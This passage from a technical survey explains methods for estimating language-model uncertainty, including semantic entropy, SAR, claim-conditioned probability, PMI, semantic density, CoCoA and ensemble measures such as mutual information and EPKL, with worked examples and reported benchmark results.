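The difficult step is grouping the answers. Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent if each *entails* the other, meaning that a reader could infer either one from the other. To check this, they use a small natural language inference (NLI) model, which labels the relation between two texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Both texts have to include the question, because "Paris" on its own is not a claim. The algorithm compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none of them matches. When Kuhn and colleagues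 labelled 300 generated answers by hand, the NLI model was right 92.7 percent of the time on trivia questions and 95.5 percent on questions about a given passage.

Those answers were mostly short, and the test is less dependable on longer ones. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, examined 120 questions with answers averaging more than 20 tokens and judged about 37 percent of the entailment predictions undesirable. Entailment can also be too strict. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year, but the year does not imply the full date, so the algorithm put the answers in different groups and the question got a high semantic entropy, although the model had not contradicted itself. When each answer is compared with only one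 member of a group, the NLI model's errors can also make the grouping depend on the order of the answers.

Even so, grouping by meaning helped considerably in the main tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran six chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and elementary mathematics. The models answered in full sentences without any supporting passage, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the reference. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy with ten samples had a mean AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for length-normalized entropy over strings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

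A simpler measure, the number of distinct meanings among the sampled answers, captures part of this signal. With a 30-billion-parameter model and ten samples per trivia question, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. The count had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. On the passage-based questions, the count did much worse, at 0.66 compared with 0.77.

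Semantic entropy excludes uncertainty about wording but still includes legitimate variety in content. If someone asks for the name of a French city, a model that assigns equal probability to Lyon, Nice and Lille will have high semantic entropy but no risk of error. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classes semantic entropy as data uncertainty and objects that the 2023 paper introduced it without proper theoretical grounding. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty.

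### Weighting tokens and samples by relevance

Even when samples are grouped by meaning, every token's probability still counts in the sums. Kuhn and colleagues concede that semantic entropy gives too much weight to words that carry little of the meaning. Duan and colleagues address this with *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (SAR), which applies one correction to tokens and another to whole samples.

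The token correction first measures how much each token matters. It deletes the token, uses a sentence-similarity model to compare the shortened text with the original, and takes one minus the similarity as the token's relevance. It then divides the relevances by their total to get weights w that add up to one, and computes a weighted average of the negative log-probabilities:

TokenSAR(y) = Σ w_l × (−ln P(y_l | y₁, …, y_{l−1}, x))

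In one of their examples, the question is what the ratio of mass to volume is called, and the answer is "density of an object". Suppose the model gives one of the four words a probability of 0.2 and each of the others 0.9, and the weights are as follows.

| | density | of | an | object | Plain average | TokenSAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | | |
| Doubt about "of" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
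| Doubt about "density" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 1.16 |

The plain average does not distinguish the two cases, while TokenSAR is more than six times as high when the uncertainty is about the word that answers the question. The quality of the result depends on the similarity model. If removing "not" barely changes the similarity score, the word gets a low weight even though it reverses the answer.

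Duan and colleagues had a 13-billion-parameter model answer questions about passages and sorted the tokens in its answers by relevance. The least relevant tokens accounted for most of the total uncertainty, partly because most tokens had low relevance and the comparison used sums, not averages.

The correction for samples replaces the yes-or-no entailment test with a degree of similarity s between 0 and 1. Each sampled answer y_j gets credit for the other answers that resemble it:

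−ln( P(y_j | x) + (1/t) Σ s(y_j, y_k) P(y_k | x) )

The sum runs over the other samples, t sets how much the agreement counts, and the final score is the average over all samples. With t = 1 and similarities of exactly 0 or 1, the quantity inside the logarithm is the probability of the meaning, which is 0.9 for either wording of "Paris". Intermediate similarities reduce the problem with the launch date. If "1998" and "1 October 1998" have probability 0.5 each and a similarity of 0.8, each scores −ln 0.9, or 0.11, whereas treating them as separate meanings would give an entropy of 0.69.

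Duan and colleagues tested four chat models of 13 and 33 billion parameters on trivia and science questions, with five samples per question. The token correction alone had a mean AUROC of 0.678, which is better than length-normalized entropy (0.644) but hardly better than unnormalized entropy (0.675). The sample correction alone reached 0.727 and the two together 0.724, so the gain came almost entirely from agreement among the samples. Semantic entropy is meant to improve on unnormalized entropy but scored lower, at 0.653.

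### Whether another word would change the claim

In longer texts a model also has to choose which fact to mention next. When Farquhar and colleagues regenerated sentences from GPT-4's biographies of little-known people, one version might describe the person's family and the next their profession. The sentences differed in meaning but did not contradict each other. To deal with this, they broke each biography into separate claims and had a model write six questions that each claim could answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and each claim was scored by the average semantic entropy over its questions. On 150 claims, 45 of them false, this detected errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true, though it takes 18 extra answers per claim.

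*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) avoids resampling by using the alternatives to each word in a single output. The paper distinguishes uncertainty about which claim to make, how to word it, and what it should assert. Only the last bears on whether the claim is true, so the paper's measure, *claim-conditioned probability* (CCP), is designed to leave out the other two.

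The method takes the most probable words at a position, puts each one in place of the word that the model wrote, and gives the NLI model both versions of the text up to that point. An alternative that entails the original has kept its meaning. One that contradicts the original makes the same kind of claim with different content, and a neutral one has changed the subject. CCP is then a ratio of probabilities:

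CCP = Σ P(words that keep the meaning) / Σ P(words that keep or contradict it)

Suppose that a model has written "She studied painting" and that its probabilities for the last word were these.

| Word | Probability | NLI label | Counted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| painting | 0.30 | entailment | numerator and denominator |
| art | 0.15 | entailment | numerator and denominator |
| acting | 0.10 | contradiction | denominator |
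| sculpture | 0.05 | contradiction | denominator |
| under | 0.40 | neutral | neither |

The word's own probability is 0.30, while its CCP is 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75. Most of the apparent doubt was about whether to name her subject or her teacher. The CCP also depends on the NLI labels. Fadeeva and colleagues give "art" and "painting" as two wordings of one claim, but studying art does not strictly imply studying painting. If the NLI model labels "art" as neutral, the CCP falls to 0.30 / 0.45, or 0.67.

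The method scores a claim by multiplying the CCPs of its words and subtracting the product from one. Function words such as "the" get a CCP of 1. The system highlights claims whose score exceeds a threshold chosen on validation data. It needs access to the generator's token probabilities and a separate model to split the text into claims.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies written by seven models in four languages, using an automatic fact-checker to label each claim as true or false. CCP clearly improved on the baselines, including claim probability, perplexity and maximum token entropy. In human evaluation, the fact-checker based on CCP was competitive with one that uses outside knowledge. In one example, a biography of Madonna, CCP flagged an incorrect number of Grammy awards, while plain probability flagged a correct claim.

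Dropping the neutral alternatives also discards information about how improbable the written word was. If a sampled word has probability 0.02 and every alternative changes the subject, its CCP is 1. That is reasonable if the word's probability was low only because the text could have continued in many other ways, but it would be misleading if the probability was low because the model had little information about this kind of claim.

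### Subtracting what is likely without the source

Wording and topic make a sound answer look doubtful. Generic fluency has the opposite effect, as with the summarizer from the first section that wrote "All images are copyrighted". *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the probability of the output y given the input x with its probability when the model has no input:

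PMI(x; y) = ln P(y | x) − ln P(y)

If a stock sentence has probability 0.2 both with and without the article, its PMI is zero. If a sentence naming a particular village has probability 0.2 with the article and 0.001 without it, its PMI is 5.3. The two sentences have the same sequence probability, but only the second sentence's probability depends on the article. To serve as an uncertainty score, PMI must be negated and is usually divided by length. For PMI, Fadeeva and colleagues cite 2019 work by Takayama and Arase on chatbots that gave bland replies to almost any remark.

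However, a PMI near zero is weak evidence of error. After "the United States of", the word "America" is almost certain with or without the source article, so its PMI is close to zero even when it is correct. Conversely, a rare word can have a large PMI even if it is only modestly probable given the source, because its probability without the source is so low.

*Conditional PMI*, from 2022 work by van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister on summarization, applies the subtraction only where the model is unsure. At each position it scores a candidate token by

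ln P(y_l | y₁, …, y_{l−1}, x) − λ ln P(y_l | y₁, …, y_{l−1})

where λ is a small positive weight. The second term applies only when the token entropy given the source is at least some threshold τ, and elsewhere the score is the ordinary log-probability. The reasoning is that an unsure summarizer tends to fall back on words that are common in summaries generally, and these may have no support in the article. "America" keeps its full score, because the entropy at that position is low.

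Van der Poel and colleagues used this score to choose the summary's words during beam search, not just to grade a finished summary. The model might, for example, be unsure where an event took place.

| Candidate | Probability with the article | Probability without it | Score with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.30 | 0.40 | −1.11 |
| Leeds | 0.25 | 0.01 | −0.93 |

Ordinary greedy decoding would write "London", while conditional PMI ranks "Leeds" higher because the article makes it much more likely. On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, the method lowered the probability of unsupported tokens while keeping standard quality scores about the same. It needs a second set of probabilities from a language model without the article as input, and λ and τ need tuning. It also rewards dependence on the source even when the output is wrong, so a model that misreads the article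 and writes "Leeds" for "Leicester" gets the same reward.

### Density among sampled answers

Semantic entropy gives one number per question, so if a model samples both "Paris" and "London", both answers get the score 0.33. *Semantic density* gives each answer its own score. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, define it as a weighted average of how close the answer y is to a set of reference answers y_i, which the model generates for the same question:

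SD(y | x) = Σ P(y_i | x) K(y, y_i) / Σ P(y_i | x)

The closeness K is one minus an NLI model's probability of contradiction minus half its probability of a neutral relation, so it is 1 for equivalent answers, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 0 for contradictory ones. In the capital-city example, "Paris" has a semantic density of 0.9 and "London" 0.1. A high density means confidence, unlike a high entropy. In practice, Qiu and Miikkulainen use length-normalized probabilities and a form of beam search designed to find diverse answers.

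Because of its name, semantic density can be confused with the density measures that compare an input with training examples. It needs no such examples, because it compares an answer only with other answers to the same question. Malinin and Gales's translation models copied French sentences, which were far from the training data, but a copy would still have a high semantic density if all the samples repeated it.

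Qiu and Miikkulainen compared semantic density with six other scores, using seven models and four question-answering datasets. Semantic density had the best AUROC in 26 of the 28 combinations, and on trivia questions it ranged from 0.83 to 0.87. Semantic entropy never exceeded 0.69 on any dataset. The comparison puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage, because the test set included up to ten different answers to each question. Semantic entropy is computed per question, so it gives all ten the same value and cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. This does not explain the whole lead, because semantic density still did consistently well when the answers from each beam were evaluated separately, which leaves at most one per question. The length-normalized probability of the answer, which is also specific to one answer, was sometimes close behind. On trivia questions with Llama 3 70B,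 the two tied at 0.828.

Performance fell only slightly as long as there were at least four reference answers. Semantic density lost in two cases, both times to a score that uses agreement among answers but no probabilities. Qiu and Miikkulainen found that the model's sequence probabilities were badly calibrated in both cases.

### Multiplying confidence by agreement

*CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a score based on an answer's probability by one based on its agreement with other samples. The justification comes from *minimum Bayes risk* decoding, an older method of choosing an output in machine translation. This method treats the model's distribution as a guess at what the right answer might be, and picks the output with the lowest expected loss against answers drawn from it. That expected loss can then serve as the output's uncertainty.

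Different losses give different scores. The zero-one penalty that Aichberger and colleagues use leads again to 1 − P(y | x). If the loss is one minus the similarity of the two answers, the expected loss is the answer's average dissimilarity to the samples. CoCoA multiplies that dissimilarity by a score u taken from the token probabilities, such as the negative log-probability or the perplexity:

U(y | x) = u(y | x) × (1/M) Σ (1 − s(y, y_i))

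Here y_i are M sampled answers. Suppose a long answer has a negative log-probability of 3. If its average dissimilarity to the samples is 0.05, the product of the two is 0.15, and the low probability was probably due to wording. If the dissimilarity is 0.6, the product is 1.8.

The argument for multiplying the two scores is mostly empirical, because the theory supports it only loosely. The score u depends only on the answer being judged, so it factors out of the expectation, and any other non-negative factor would fit the framework equally well. The answer in the main experiments also came from greedy decoding, which does not search for the output with the lowest risk. Adding the two scores worked less well than multiplying them, perhaps because a negative log-probability can be in the tens while the dissimilarity never exceeds one.

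The experiments used three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, two translation datasets and XSum. The table shows the average PRR for Llama 3.1 8B. Vashurin and colleagues calculated PRR only up to a rejection rate of 50%, so the values are not comparable with a PRR over the full curve.

| Score | Questions | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
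| Agreement with samples | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Product of the two | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Product, with agreement predicted | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The product did better than either of its parts for all three models on all three tasks. The improvement was largest in translation, where there are many ways to word a good output. In summarization, agreement was almost useless on its own for Llama but still improved the product.

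Sampling makes the method slow. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that CoCoA might require too much computation where response time is critical. The last row of the table shows a faster version, in which a small network predicts the dissimilarity from the hidden states of the greedy output. The network learns from sampled answers to example inputs and needs no correctness labels. After training, the system generates only one output per input, and for Llama, PRR fell by at most 0.02.

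The product also inherits the weaknesses of its similarity model. Two solutions to a mathematics problem can differ in only one digit, in which case the score counts a real disagreement as agreement. In creative writing, where samples ought to differ, the score can count normal variation as disagreement.

### Errors that the model repeats

None of these corrections helps when a model has learned something false and outputs it every time. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95, and ten sampled answers all agree. Semantic entropy is zero and semantic density is at its maximum. The CoCoA score is zero whatever the answer's probability, because one of its factors is zero. The agreement further lowers the uncertainty measured by SAR, and CCP uncertainty is low because few alternatives would contradict the claim. PMI doesn't help either, because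 "Sydney" is far more likely after this question than without it.

Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect *confabulations*, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another random seed might change them. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the correct protein variant and sometimes a different one. They exclude errors caused by false statements in the training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and cases in which training has rewarded a model for misleading people.

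How much this matters depends on what share of errors are arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the share is large, because semantic entropy predicted wrong answers better than a classifier trained on hidden states, even though such a classifier can in principle learn to recognize consistent errors too. But the classifier was a simple logistic regression with only 400 training examples from each dataset. It may have done worse because it detected errors of all kinds poorly, so the result doesn't establish how common consistent errors are.

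## Disagreement between models as a sign of missing knowledge

A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia will not contradict itself, but a separately trained model might answer "Canberra". Their disagreement would be a reason to doubt both answers. An *ensemble* is a group of separately trained models. Malinin and Gales build theirs by training the same architecture on the same data from different random starting weights.

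The usual justification is Bayesian. A *prior* distribution gives every possible setting of the model's weights a probability before training. The training data turn it into a *posterior* distribution, which favours the settings that fit the data. Nobody can compute the posterior of a large neural network exactly, so a few trained models stand in for it. The argument from disagreement to missing knowledge then has three premises:

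1. The members of the ensemble are a fair sample of the models that the training data leave plausible.
2. Where the training data were plentiful, plausible models make nearly the same prediction.
3. Where the data were scarce, plausible models make different predictions.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to conclude that disagreement between models is a sign of missing knowledge, but treating agreement as a sign of knowledge also requires premise 3.

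A coin of unknown bias shows why the amount of data should matter. Suppose all biases are equally likely beforehand. After five heads in ten tosses, 95 percent of the posterior lies between biases of 0.23 and 0.77. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, it lies between 0.47 and 0.53. The best prediction for the next toss is 50/50 in both cases, but after 1,000 tosses almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the toss itself.

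### Splitting total uncertainty in two

Suppose M models predict the next token. Model m assigns token k the probability p_m(k), and the average over the models is the predictive posterior p̄(k). *Total uncertainty* is the entropy of this average, H(p̄).

*Expected data uncertainty* is the average of the models' individual entropies, (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m). *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* explains that committing to a single model means treating its distribution as exactly right, so any remaining entropy must come from the task. Since nobody knows which model is right, the measure averages over all of them.

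The remaining part is the *mutual information* (MI) between the token and the model's parameters. It is the average KL divergence from each model to the averaged prediction:

MI = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_m(k) ln( p_m(k) / p̄(k) )

Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference gives two sums:

MI = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_m(k) ln p_m(k) − Σ_k [ (1/M) Σ_m p_m(k) ] ln p̄(k)

The first sum is minus the average entropy of the models. The square bracket equals p̄(k), so the second term, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Rearranging gives the decomposition:

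H(p̄) = MI + (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

Total uncertainty is therefore knowledge uncertainty, measured by MI, plus expected data uncertainty. MI is also how much uncertainty about the token would fall, on average, if we learned which model was right. For the coin, total uncertainty is 0.693 nats after both ten and a thousand tosses, but MI falls from 0.040 to 0.0005 nats. The same identity holds for whole outputs.

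### Two other measures of disagreement

Models can also be compared directly with each other. *Expected pairwise KL divergence* (EPKL) averages the divergence over all ordered pairs, including each model paired with itself:

EPKL = (1/M²) Σ_i Σ_j KL(p_i‖p_j)

Malinin and Gales introduced a third measure, *reverse mutual information* (RMI), which swaps the two distributions in the formula for MI:

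RMI = (1/M) Σ_m KL(p̄‖p_m)

A simple relation connects the three. Let T be total uncertainty, D expected data uncertainty, and C the average *cross-entropy* between models, which is the expected value of −ln p_j(k) when one model p_i generates the token k and another model p_j scores it:

C = −Σ_k p̄(k) (1/M) Σ_m ln p_m(k)

Each KL divergence is a cross-entropy minus the entropy of its first distribution. Averaging over the models then gives MI = T − D, RMI = C − T and EPKL = C − D. It follows that

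EPKL − MI = (C − D) − (T − D) = C − T = RMI

RMI cannot be negative, so EPKL is never smaller than MI.

The table applies these definitions to two pairs of models choosing between two tokens. All values are in nats.

| | Opposed pair | Agreeing pair |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) |
| Averaged prediction | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Total uncertainty | 0.693 | 0.693 |
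| Expected data uncertainty | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| MI | 0.368 | 0 |
| RMI | 0.511 | 0 |
| EPKL | 0.879 | 0 |

Total uncertainty is the same for both pairs because it depends only on the averaged prediction. For the agreeing pair, the question may have two equally good answers. In the opposed pair, each model assigns fairly high probability to its own answer, and at least one model's probabilities are badly wrong.

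MI and RMI differ because KL divergence averages over its first distribution, so tokens with very low probability under that distribution hardly count. MI averages over each model's own prediction, so it is large when a model assigns high probability to a token that the ensemble as a whole does not. RMI averages over the ensemble's prediction, so it is large when a model assigns almost no probability to a token that is likely under the ensemble.

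The difference between MI and RMI grows as the models' predictions become more extreme. If the opposed pair predicts (0.999, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.999), MI rises from 0.368 to 0.685, but RMI rises from 0.511 to 2.761. MI cannot exceed ln M, which is 0.693 for two models, because the average gives a token at least 1/M of the probability that any one model gives it. RMI and EPKL have no upper limit, and both become infinite if one model gives a likely token zero probability. They increase more than MI when confident models disagree, but they also depend more on whether the models' smallest probabilities are accurate.

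### Which measure splits the total

Malinin and Gales write that only MI "cleanly" decomposes into total and data uncertainty. MI is total uncertainty minus data uncertainty, and both are entropies with a clear interpretation. EPKL subtracts the same data uncertainty from C instead. For the opposed pair, C is 1.204, which is more than the entropy of any distribution over two tokens, so C cannot be the entropy of the prediction. RMI subtracts total uncertainty from C and has no separate term for data uncertainty.

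Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) call this conclusion erroneous in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*. If C is the total, it splits just as exactly into 0.325 and an EPKL of 0.879. They object to MI because it treats the averaged prediction as though it were the truth. If the opposed pair contains the only two plausible models, the true probabilities are either (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9), not the average (0.5, 0.5). The distance to the average therefore understates how wrong a model might be.

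The same group later put all three measures into one scheme. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) defines total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the predicting model and the true model. The true model is unknown, so each measure needs a substitute. The measures differ in what they use as that substitute and what they use to make the prediction.

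| Knowledge measure | What predicts | Stand-in for the truth | Total = data part + knowledge part, opposed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI | A random member | The averaged prediction | 0.693 = 0.325 + 0.368 |
| RMI | The averaged prediction | A random member | 1.204 = 0.693 + 0.511 |
| EPKL | A random member | An independently drawn member | 1.204 = 0.325 + 0.879 |

In every row the parts add up to the total, but the terms mean different things in different rows. In the row for RMI, the data part is the quantity that Malinin and Gales call total uncertainty. Schweighofer and colleagues accept this because they define data uncertainty as a property of the predicting model rather than of the world. They also point out that the averaged prediction is the only stand-in that guarantees finite values.

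A decision-theoretic argument favours the ordinary total. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) measures uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. If the penalty is the negative log-probability of the correct token, the best action is to report the averaged prediction, and the expected penalty is the entropy of that prediction, which is 0.693 for the opposed pair. Learning which model is right would reduce the expected penalty to 0.325, and MI is the difference. C would be the expected penalty for predicting with one model chosen at random. MI therefore suits a system that reports the averaged prediction and is scored by this penalty, even if the average matches none of the plausible models.

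In practice, the choice of formula may matter less than the choice of models. Schweighofer and colleagues (2023) tested MI and EPKL on image classifiers, using four ways to obtain several models. The two tasks were to separate ordinary test images from unfamiliar images and from natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. The table gives the AUROC.

| Source of the models | Unfamiliar images, MI | Unfamiliar images, EPKL | Difficult images, MI | Difficult images, EPKL |
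|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling during training | 0.675 | 0.689 | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| Randomly switching off parts of one network | 0.682 | 0.720 | 0.829 | 0.860 |
| An ensemble of last layers only | 0.561 | 0.605 | 0.694 | 0.813 |
| Different pretrained networks | 0.717 | 0.718 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

EPKL did better in seven of the eight comparisons, often by a small margin. Changing the source of the models usually had a larger effect than changing the measure. The AUROC of MI on unfamiliar images rose from 0.561 to 0.717 when the models were whole pretrained networks instead of last layers.

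### Whether a few restarts represent the plausible models

According to premise 1, the ensemble is a fair sample of the plausible models, but this sample is usually very small. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) note in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the compute needed for training tends to limit ensembles of neural networks to between five and ten members, and they expect such ensembles to miss the less probable models. If a group of models that predict something different has a 10 percent posterior probability, five independent draws from the posterior would miss that group 59 percent of the time, and ten draws would miss it 35 percent of the time.

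There is also the question of whether random restarts are draws from the posterior at all. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, a preprint, examines two situations in which they are not. One is a linear model with more weights than training examples. Training adjusts the weights only in directions that the examples constrain, and leaves the rest at their random starting values. The variance of the ensemble's predictions for an input is then

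ensemble variance = α² s

where α is the spread of the starting weights and s measures how far the input extends in directions that the data do not cover. The corresponding Bayesian calculation gives τ² s, where τ is the spread of the true weights under the prior. Doubling α therefore quadruples the disagreement, although neither the data nor the problem has changed. Young simulated models with 60 weights and 20 training examples, and the measured variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9 percent.

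This is a serious objection to the size of the number, but less so to its use for ranking. Both formulas contain the same s, so they rank inputs identically for a given ensemble. Young also cites 2018 work by Osband and colleagues that shows how to turn restarts into posterior samples by drawing the starting weights from the prior and anchoring the training to them.

The other situation is worse for ensembles, because training removes the disagreement. Each instance of Young's problem has a hidden switch with two equally likely settings. The answer to a query is A with probability 0.9 under one setting and 0.1 under the other, but the instance's data contain no information about the switch. The two plausible models are therefore the opposed pair from the earlier example, and the correct MI is 0.368. A network trained on many such instances does best by giving A a probability of 0.5, so every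 ensemble member learns to do that. In Young's experiment, the MI of ensembles of eight small networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end.

These ensembles make the right prediction and have the right total uncertainty. But their members look like the agreeing pair, so the split attributes all of the uncertainty to the data. An ensemble of true posterior samples, with half its members predicting 0.9 and half 0.1, would give the correct value.

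Young's proof applies when the training objective has a single best solution and every ensemble member gets close to it. Young associates this situation with models trained across many related tasks, including models that learn from examples in their input. An ensemble trained once on one dataset is closer to the linear case, and Young places practical ensembles somewhere between these two cases.

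### Whether data bring agreement and ignorance brings conflict

Premise 2 depends on what counts as plentiful data. In Young's problem, more data of the same kind would never reveal the setting of the switch, but a few observed answers to the query would. Young therefore rejects the common definition of knowledge uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more training data would remove, unless the definition states where the new data come from. For example, a translation model can train on a million more sentences of parliamentary debate without learning a slang word that never occurs in them.

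Premise 3 is the most vulnerable to shared mistakes. Members trained on the same text, with the same architecture and training method, can have the same gaps in knowledge. If the text often calls Sydney the capital of Australia, every member may repeat the error, and MI, RMI and EPKL will then all be close to zero, even if more members of the same kind are added.

The Bayesian theory excludes part of this problem by assumption. Schweighofer and colleagues (2023) assume that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution. Wimmer and colleagues regard a violation of that assumption as another source of knowledge uncertainty, which analyses often omit because it is hard to treat formally. Separately, false statements in the training data can make even an exact posterior concentrate on the wrong answer.

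Some evidence does support premise 3. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on irregular polygons. Disagreement rose, as the premise predicts, but so did the estimate of data uncertainty. They repeated the test with a *Laplace approximation*, which draws variants of a single trained network from a bell-shaped distribution around its weights, and almost all of the increase appeared as knowledge uncertainty. Both tests used the same formulas, so the split between data and knowledge uncertainty depended on how the researchers had obtained the models.

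Malinin and Gales's translation ensemble is a case closer to text generation. It copied French sentences with high confidence, but this copying affected its measures of disagreement much less than its total uncertainty. Members of an ensemble can make the same mistake and still assign it different probabilities.

### What the two parts measure

The names would still be disputed even with a perfect sample of plausible models. The table shows four states of belief about p, the probability that the next token is A instead of B. The best prediction is 50/50 in all four.

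| Belief about p | Total | Expected data uncertainty | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either 0 or 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Either 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Any value from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

MI is lower in the third row than in the first two, even though someone who considers every value of p equally likely seems to know less than someone who has narrowed it down to two. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that MI measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. They also expect a measure of ignorance to stay the same when a belief shifts without becoming wider, but MI rises from 0.020 to 0.075 when the two candidates for p change from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8 and 1.0.

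Wimmer and colleagues do not dispute the mathematics. Under the belief in the first row, seeing a single token would reveal the value of p, so the token does carry the most information. There is also a practical case for this ranking. Someone deciding whether to trust a prediction may care more about how far it could move than about how many values of p remain possible, and learning the true p would move the prediction by 0.5 in the first row and by an average of 0.25 in the third.

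The data term is harder to defend as a measure of the noise in a task. It averages over models that may be wrong, so it can be too high or too low. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1 and 100 percent of two standard datasets, using ensembles and Laplace approximations. In three of the four cases, the estimate of data uncertainty fell as the training set grew, even though the noise in a task does not depend on the amount of training data. The estimate of knowledge uncertainty was mostly low even when the models had few training examples and performed poorly, so the data term had evidently included some of the uncertainty caused by missing knowledge.

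Wimmer and colleagues also question whether knowledge uncertainty and data uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. A learner who has seen no data should arguably have maximum total uncertainty and maximum knowledge uncertainty. If the two maximums are equal, data uncertainty must then be zero for the sum to hold, even when the task is to predict a fair coin toss. They suggest that subtracting an ideal measure of knowledge uncertainty from the total would give only a lower bound on data uncertainty.

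Bickford Smith and colleagues describe the parts as estimates, which explains many of these results. Under the belief in the third row, MI predicts that further tosses of a coin will eventually remove 0.193 nats of uncertainty. They will remove nothing if the coin is fair, and all 0.693 nats if it has two heads. Because 0.193 is an average over everything the learner considers possible, it may be far from the actual reduction. In simulations with very simple models and exact Bayesian updating, the error in the estimate could be large with little data and shrank as data accumulated. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that a proper definition of the reducible part requires a loss function, a learning method and a plan for gathering data.

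They also explain why MI can still be useful. It is commonly used to choose which examples a person should label next. In their experiments, choosing the examples with the highest MI produced better models than choosing those with the highest total entropy, although total entropy was often closer to the reduction that unlimited data would bring. They suggest this is because MI better estimates how much the next label will reveal about the model's parameters, which is what matters when labels arrive a few at a time.

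A score used only to rank inputs can still be useful when the sizes of the two parts are wrong, but the ranking needs to be tested on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) found that how well the different measures can be told apart varies substantially between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They also found that measures of knowledge uncertainty have limitations on unfamiliar data, although their name suggests they are suited to it.

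## Malinin and Gales's ensemble measures for whole sequences

Summing over the vocabulary gives exact values of MI, RMI and EPKL for a single token. For a whole translation, the same formulas require a sum over every possible output, which is infeasible. Malinin and Gales (ICLR 2021) worked out which of these measures can be estimated from a few sampled outputs. They then tested how well the estimates detected bad outputs and, separately, unfamiliar inputs. The best measure for one task was often not the best for the other.

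### Two ways to average the models

An ensemble needs a single predictive posterior over texts, and there are two ways to build one from M models. *Sequence averaging* takes the mean of the probabilities that the models give to a complete output:

P_seq(y | x) = (1/M) Σ_m Π_l P_m(y_l | y₁, …, y_{l−1}, x)

*Token averaging* takes the mean at every step and multiplies the means:

P_tok(y | x) = Π_l (1/M) Σ_m P_m(y_l | y₁, …, y_{l−1}, x)

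Malinin and Gales call sequence averaging the "expectation of products" and token averaging the "product of expectations". Suppose that one model always writes A and another always writes B. For two-token outputs, sequence averaging gives AA and BB a probability of one half each, while token averaging gives AA, AB, BA and BB a quarter each.

Sampling from the sequence average means picking a model at random and using it to generate the whole text. Sampling from the token average repeats the random pick before every token, so it can produce AB, which neither model would generate alone.

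The sequence average also has a token-by-token form. Dividing the probability of the first l tokens by the probability of the first l − 1 gives

P_seq(y_l | y₁, …, y_{l−1}, x) = Σ_m w_m P_m(y_l | y₁, …, y_{l−1}, x)

where the weight w_m is proportional to the probability that model m gave to the text so far. Once the text starts with A, the model that always writes A has all the weight. Under token averaging, both models keep a weight of one half whatever the text contains.

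Token averaging worked better in practice, although sequence averaging fits Bayesian theory better. The posterior describes a belief about which single model is right, and every token is evidence about that. The table compares both ensembles with the average single model. Better translations have higher BLEU scores, and better transcriptions have a lower word error rate, which is the number of word errors divided by the length of the correct transcript.

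| | Single model | Token averaging | Sequence averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, BLEU | 28.8 | 30.1 | 29.9 |
| English–French, BLEU | 45.4 | 46.5 | 46.3 |
| Clean speech, word error rate | 5.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Difficult speech, word error rate | 14.7% | 11.3% | 12.6% |

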